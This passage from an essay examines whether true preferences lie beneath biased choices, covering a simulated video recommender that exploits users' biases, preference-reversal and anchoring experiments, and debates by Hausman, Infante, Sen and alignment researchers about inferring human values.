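Suppose one video is close to what the user likes, with $\Delta_R^2 = 0.05$, but has few tricks that work on her, with $\Delta_p^2 = 0.6$. She'll finish it with probability $e^{-0.65} \approx 0.52$, and it is worth 5 to her. A second video suits her less well, with $\Delta_R^2 = 0.15$, but has more tricks that work on her, with $\Delta_p^2 = 0.1$. She'll finish that one with probability $e^{-0.25} \approx 0.78$. The service recommends the second video, although it is worth −5 to her and she would have been better off doing something else.

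In the simulation, users of a service that had complete information about them finished about 77% of videos and were left worse off by about 2.4 a day. When a service with the same information recommended the video they would like best, they finished only about 46% but were left better off by about 3. Other services started with less information and learned from what people watched. One that started with only people's preferences did the least harm, but became more harmful as it learned which tricks worked. Another started with only information about which tricks worked. Its recommendations were the most harmful at first and improved as it learned what people liked.

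Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is more dangerous for a system to have information about people's irrationalities than about their preferences, and that it is better to learn preferences directly than to learn biases and deduce preferences from behaviour. The simulation supports this less strongly than it seems to, because its design largely determines the outcome. The tricks are worthless to the user by definition, and the service gains from using them. Both services had the same information, so the difference between losing 2.4 and gaining 3 came from their objectives.

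Their advice is also hard to follow, because most ways of learning what people want rely on what they do or say, and biases affect both. To correct Maya's choices for the effect of the default, an observer has to estimate how strongly it influences her. A canteen that makes more money on chips could use the same estimate to decide what to serve when she says nothing.

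## Whether a true preference lies beneath a biased choice

To correct Maya's choices for the default, an observer has to assume that she likes salad or chips by some definite amount, whatever the canteen serves when she says nothing. The reasoning goes like this:

1. People have consistent underlying preferences.
2. Biases distort the way they express those preferences in their choices.
3. A choice corrected for bias therefore shows what they really want.

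Economists call this kind of correction "preference purification", a phrase from Hausman. As Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) explain in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Hausman thinks that a preference is more like a judgment than a feeling. Someone prefers one thing to another if they rank it higher after considering everything they think relevant to how much they value the two. They can get this wrong, for example because they believe something false or aren't paying attention. Most people have a reasonable idea of what is good for them, so their preferences are useful evidence of it, and more useful once the mistakes are removed. But Hausman doesn't claim that people are always better off when they get what they prefer.

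Removing the mistakes from people's choices reveals a preference ranking only if they had one to begin with. Some of the best evidence that they don't comes from experiments in which people ranked the same two bets in opposite orders.

### One person, two rankings

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave students pairs of bets. One pair looked like this:

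| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. Someone with a single ranking of the bets should ask more for the bet they chose, but students often chose the safe bet and then put a higher price on the long shot. Of the 173 students, 127 did so for every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet.

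In a second experiment, students named the most they would pay for each bet instead of a selling price. In a third, 14 students played the bets for money and could win up to $8. They made each choice and named each price three times, and before the last round the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers.

| Experiment | Chose the safe bet: how often they priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot: how often they priced the safe bet higher |
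|---|---|---|
| Selling prices, imaginary bets | 83% | 6% |
| Buying prices, imaginary bets | 51% | 27% |
| Selling prices, real bets | 56% | 11% |

Careless answers can't explain this. Suppose that each student had one true ranking and sometimes slipped when choosing or pricing, and let $p$ be the probability that a student truly prefers the safe bet. The frequencies of the four combinations of choice and price then determine $p(1-p)$, however common the slips are. This product is at most 0.25, when $p$ is ½, but the answers in all three experiments require a higher value.

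Eight years later, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott ran experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics", which they reported in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979). They considered 13 possible explanations for the effect, including weak incentives and students' suspicion of psychologists. In their first experiment, 44 students answered hypothetical questions and 46 answered questions that could win them money. When students chose the safe bet, they priced the long shot higher 56% of the time without money at stake and 70% of the time with it. When they chose the long shot, they priced the safe bet higher only 10% and 13% of the time, respectively.

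Reversals in this direction made up about 27% of all pairs without money and 25% with it, so the incentives made little difference. The students who could win money chose the safe bet less often, which gave them fewer opportunities to reverse in this direction. This makes them look less consistent when reversals are counted as a share of safe-bet choices.

The effect also appears outside student samples. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found it among customers at a Las Vegas casino, even with bets that lose money on average. Practice in a market seems to make reversals less common. Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, studied the effects of repetition, feedback and trading, and Collins and James (2015) credit their work with such a reduction. Perhaps the traders gradually discovered what they preferred. Or perhaps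 they copied the prices other people were offering, which would make their answers more consistent whether or not they had a preference to discover.

### Working out a preference when someone asks

Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that choosing and pricing are different mental tasks. A person naming a price starts with the amount they could win, which is already in dollars, and doesn't reduce it enough to allow for the odds. A person choosing between two bets has no such starting point and can compare the odds directly. In the second experiment, when a long shot offered larger winnings relative to the safe bet, people put a higher price on it but were no more likely to choose it. The size of the possible loss affected their choices but not their prices.

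Many psychologists concluded that preferences are often *constructed*, meaning that people work out an answer when someone asks, and the question influences how they do it. Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler compared this to an umpire who says that a pitch is neither a ball nor a strike until he calls it. On this view, someone who chooses the safe bet but puts a higher price on the long shot may have formed two different rankings, one for each question, rather than misreported one she already had.

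People who construct some preferences while choosing can still have others that are settled. Everyone in these experiments would rather win $16 than $4 and would rather not lose $2. But they may have no fixed rate at which they trade a better chance of winning for a larger prize, and so produce one when they need it.

In 2003 Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec reported an experiment in which they showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students wrote the last two digits of their social security numbers as a dollar price and said whether they would buy each product at that price. They then stated the most they would pay, under rules that made honesty the best strategy. The fifth of students with the highest numbers offered an average of about $56 for the keyboard, compared with about $16 for the fifth with the lowest numbers.

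An irrelevant number can shift an estimate of a fact about the United Nations as well as a student's offer for a keyboard, but there may be no correct answer to how much the student really values the keyboard. Yet more than 95% of the students offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball. Ariely and his colleagues called this "coherent arbitrariness" because the prices made sense relative to each other, although their overall level was partly accidental. An economist who saw only how a student's offers varied between products might not notice anything wrong.

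Later studies mostly found a much weaker effect or none. In 2012 Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found only very weak effects on the value of ordinary goods and none on lotteries. In 2014 Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated another of the original experiments, about how much people wanted to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise, and found a much smaller effect that was not statistically significant. In 2020 Konstantinos Ioannidis, Theo Offerman and Randolph Sloof found that an obviously random price didn't affect how much people valued a bottle of wine. A 2021 review that pooled the studies still found a moderate effect on average. Each fifth of the original sample contained only about 11 students, so the threefold difference is probably a large overestimate. Preference reversals are better evidence that people construct preferences.

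### The economist in the shell

Infante and colleagues object that preference purification treats each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped in a psychological shell. The agent knows exactly what it wants, but the shell distorts its choices. No economist believes this literally, but Infante and colleagues argue that the method makes sense only if people have the abilities such an agent would have.

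They give the example of an experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Thaler. Some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, and their median valuation of the mug was $3.12. Others received the mug first and then said at what prices they would sell it, and their median was $7.12. Both groups could leave with the mug or with the money, so it is hard to see why one should value the mug at twice as much as the other. But this doesn't tell us whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 too high. (The gap itself is also disputed. In 2005 Plott and Kathryn Zeiler found none for mugs after training people in the pricing procedure.)

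The usual solution is to ask what a person would choose with unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control. Infante and colleagues test this with the example of Joe, who visits a cafeteria that sells cream cake and fruit. Joe takes whichever is at the front of the counter, and would pay slightly more for it. The manager wants to put the food he really prefers at the front. To find out which that is, she imagines SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control.

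SuperReasoner knows exactly how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, and he knows that being at the front makes neither worth more. But he can work out which to choose only if there is a correct way of weighing health against pleasure, and neither logic nor decision theory supplies one. He still feels the same pull as Joe towards the food at the front. If he can't decide which is better, he breaks no rule of reasoning by giving in to that pull, so his choices can depend on the display as much as Joe's do.

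Requiring a rational agent to rank every pair of options wouldn't help the manager. SuperReasoner would then have to invent a ranking of cake and fruit to satisfy the rule, and that ranking wouldn't be something Joe had wanted all along.

This argument shows that perfect reasoning *need* not produce a preference. Infante and colleagues assume that the relative value of cake and fruit is undetermined for Joe, but it won't be undetermined for everybody. A diabetic who wants above all to stay out of hospital, and knows what the cake would do to him, has a good reason to choose the fruit wherever it is placed. We have to find out whether a particular person has a settled preference about a particular choice, so neither side can assume the answer.

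### How Savage corrected himself

Leonard Savage once described how he corrected an inconsistency of his own, in a puzzle by Maurice Allais. The puzzle asks people to choose first between gambles 1 and 2, and then between gambles 3 and 4. Savage reduced the four gambles to prizes on a hundred lottery tickets:

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
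| 2 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| 4 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

Like many people, Savage at first preferred gamble 1 to gamble 2 and gamble 4 to gamble 3. In each pair, though, the last 89 tickets pay the same whichever gamble one picks, so only the first 11 should matter. On those tickets, gamble 1 is identical to gamble 3, and gamble 2 to gamble 4. Savage asked himself whether he would give up a certain $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000. He decided he wouldn't, switched from gamble 4 to gamble 3, and concluded he had corrected an error.

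Infante and colleagues agree that someone who accepts Savage's axioms has to change one of the two choices. But the axioms don't determine which one, and Savage could equally have kept gamble 4 and switched to gamble 2. He decided by asking himself a third question and trusting that answer more than his first two. Another person might reflect just as carefully and change the other choice. Reflection gave Savage consistent preferences, but this doesn't show that he had them before he reflected.

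The same doubt applies to statistical corrections. Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker proposed a method for doctors who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient using only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. The doctor uses prospect theory to estimate how the patient weighs probabilities and losses, then replaces those weights with the ones expected utility requires. Infante and colleagues question whether the patient made an error. A patient who had just read that a risk was 1% would say, if asked, that it was 1%. He acted *as if* he had the probability wrong only when judged by expected utility theory, which he may never have been using.

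They don't object to the doctor doing this for convenience. Economists who map unemployment have to assign each worker one home, even workers who have two, and nobody thinks this reveals where those workers really live. A doctor may similarly need a tidy version of her patient's preferences to reach a decision, but she shouldn't tell the family that it is what he truly wanted.

### The dieter at the counter and at the mirror

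Hausman replied that we can often tell what someone prefers without imagining an inner agent. Suppose Joe cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. He probably prefers fruit to cake, even on days when he buys cake.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden answer in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016) by adding detail. Their Joe cares about his health and his waistline, but also thinks that small pleasures matter and that life should have room for spontaneity. In the cafeteria, hungry and looking at the cake, he decides that today is a good day to have some. Later, in front of the mirror and no longer hungry, he regrets it. But if he had brought too little money for the cake, he would have regretted that in the cafeteria. In each situation he can regret what he decided in the other, so we can't tell from regret alone which judgement to believe. Asking Joe which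 situation brings out his true self doesn't help either, because his answer may depend on where he is when we ask.

Plans depend on circumstances too, which complicates the common response of siding with the Joe who plans ahead and blaming the cake on present bias. Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked workers to choose a free snack for a particular time the following week. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy than those who chose just after lunch, even when the snack would arrive at the same time. Every snack was a week away, so nobody was choosing between now and later. If the true preference is the one in the plan, it isn't clear whether that means the plan from after lunch or the one from late afternoon.

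If Joe agrees, even while eating the cake, that he would rather not be eating it, then his judgments before and during the meal match, and it is reasonable to call eating the cake a failure of self-control. Many smokers are in this position. Joe may also have been naive about what he would buy, but that isn't a mistake about what was worth eating. The case that Infante and colleagues describe is harder, because Joe endorses each choice when he makes it. An observer who calls one of those choices a bias is favoring Joe's judgment at one time over his judgment at another.

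### The last apple

Sometimes choices look inconsistent even though the preferences behind them don't conflict. The economist Amartya Sen gave the example of a dinner guest who sees one apple left in the fruit basket. She would like it, but it would be rude to take the last one, so she takes nothing. If there were two apples, she would take one.

If we record only what she picks, she chose nothing over an apple and would have chosen the same apple over nothing. This breaks the weak axiom of revealed preference, and an observer who treated every such reversal as a bias would mistake her manners for an error. In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would go home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. The guest would leave because of what the offer of cocaine suggests about the acquaintance, even though the tea is no worse.

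Describing the options more fully can remove an apparent inconsistency, but if every detail can count as part of an option, no choice can ever be inconsistent, and a person can have no biases of this kind. "Taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" are different acts, so someone who would do the second but not the first is consistent. Infante and colleagues point out that Joe may likewise see his options as "the cake at the front" and "the apple at the back", and if those are different things from the cake at the back and the apple at the front, he has never contradicted himself.

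The philosopher John Broome suggested that we should treat two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference between them. It is reasonable to care about being rude, but hard to see why anyone should care where the cake is. Judging what is worth caring about requires a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, though nearly everyone would accept the one needed in Sen's example.

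### Mistakes that people would admit

Some choices are still plainly mistakes, as Infante and colleagues accept. Energy companies often sell exactly the same gas and electricity under different tariffs, and customers frequently pick one that costs them more. We can safely assume that they would rather pay less. The man who ordered soup because he thought the fish had run out would say that he had made a mistake, and so would someone who bought traditional light bulbs without knowing what they cost to run. In each case the mistake is about a fact, and the person would choose differently on learning it.

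Lichtenstein and Slovic showed how far this test can go when, after their third experiment, they interviewed 11 students who had reversed their preferences and tried to talk them out of it. If pointing out the inconsistency didn't work, the interviewer explained how to exploit it. Suppose a student prefers the safe bet but values the long shot at 500 points and the safe bet at 400. The interviewer could sell him the long shot for 500, give him the safe bet in exchange for it, buy the safe bet back for 400, and repeat, gaining 100 points each time.

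Six students changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, three more did so only after hearing about this scheme, and two refused. One student admitted that when he priced a bet he hadn't been thinking about his chance of winning, which was only 7 in 36, and this looks like an oversight. Another said that his two methods were "sound enough" for betting and that he wouldn't change them. Some of those who changed their answers may have been responding to pressure, since the interviewer pushed harder the longer they refused. Even so, the same pattern of answers seems to have been a mistake for some students and not for others.

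An observer can also manage without a complete ranking of a person's preferences. Suppose a woman values the mug at $3.12 when choosing and $7.12 when selling. Either way, she would prefer the mug to $2 and $10 to the mug, so someone deciding whether to buy her the mug for $2, or sell hers for $10, knows enough to decide. Her preference is unclear only for amounts between $3.12 and $7.12. Bernheim and Rangel's rule, which ranks two options only when a person's choices between them agree, leaves the same range unranked.

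Thoma (2024), in *Reply to Hausman*, suggests that the mental states behind our choices are often partial evaluations, which concern particular aspects of the options, rather than Hausman's total ones. Joe may have no settled overall preference between cake and fruit, but he definitely likes cream and wants to be healthy. The cafeteria manager could still learn both facts and offer him a healthier cake.

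### The reasons behind a ranking

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, make a similar case to researchers who want AI systems to act on human values. They object that the usual reward functions assume people can always weigh their values against each other. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy, where she risks serious poverty, and moving to a country where she would be comfortable but have no political freedom. She may prefer neither option without being indifferent between them. If she were indifferent, a slightly higher salary abroad should be enough to make her move, but it may well not be.

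They propose that people first judge the options by separate standards, such as freedom and security, then weigh these judgments against each other as far as they can, and finally act. The weighing may leave some options unranked. One mathematical way to represent these gaps is to give each option a range of values instead of a single number, so that the mug is worth somewhere between $3.12 and $7.12. A program that used ranges could detect a hard choice and ask the person about it, whereas a program with one number per option would always find a winner or a tie.

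A more basic complaint is that even a complete ranking leaves out *why* someone prefers one thing to another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think an AI system needs to know this to predict what people would want in new situations. Suppose two guests both leave the last apple in the basket, one out of politeness and the other because she doesn't like apples. If the host brings out more apples, only the first will want one.
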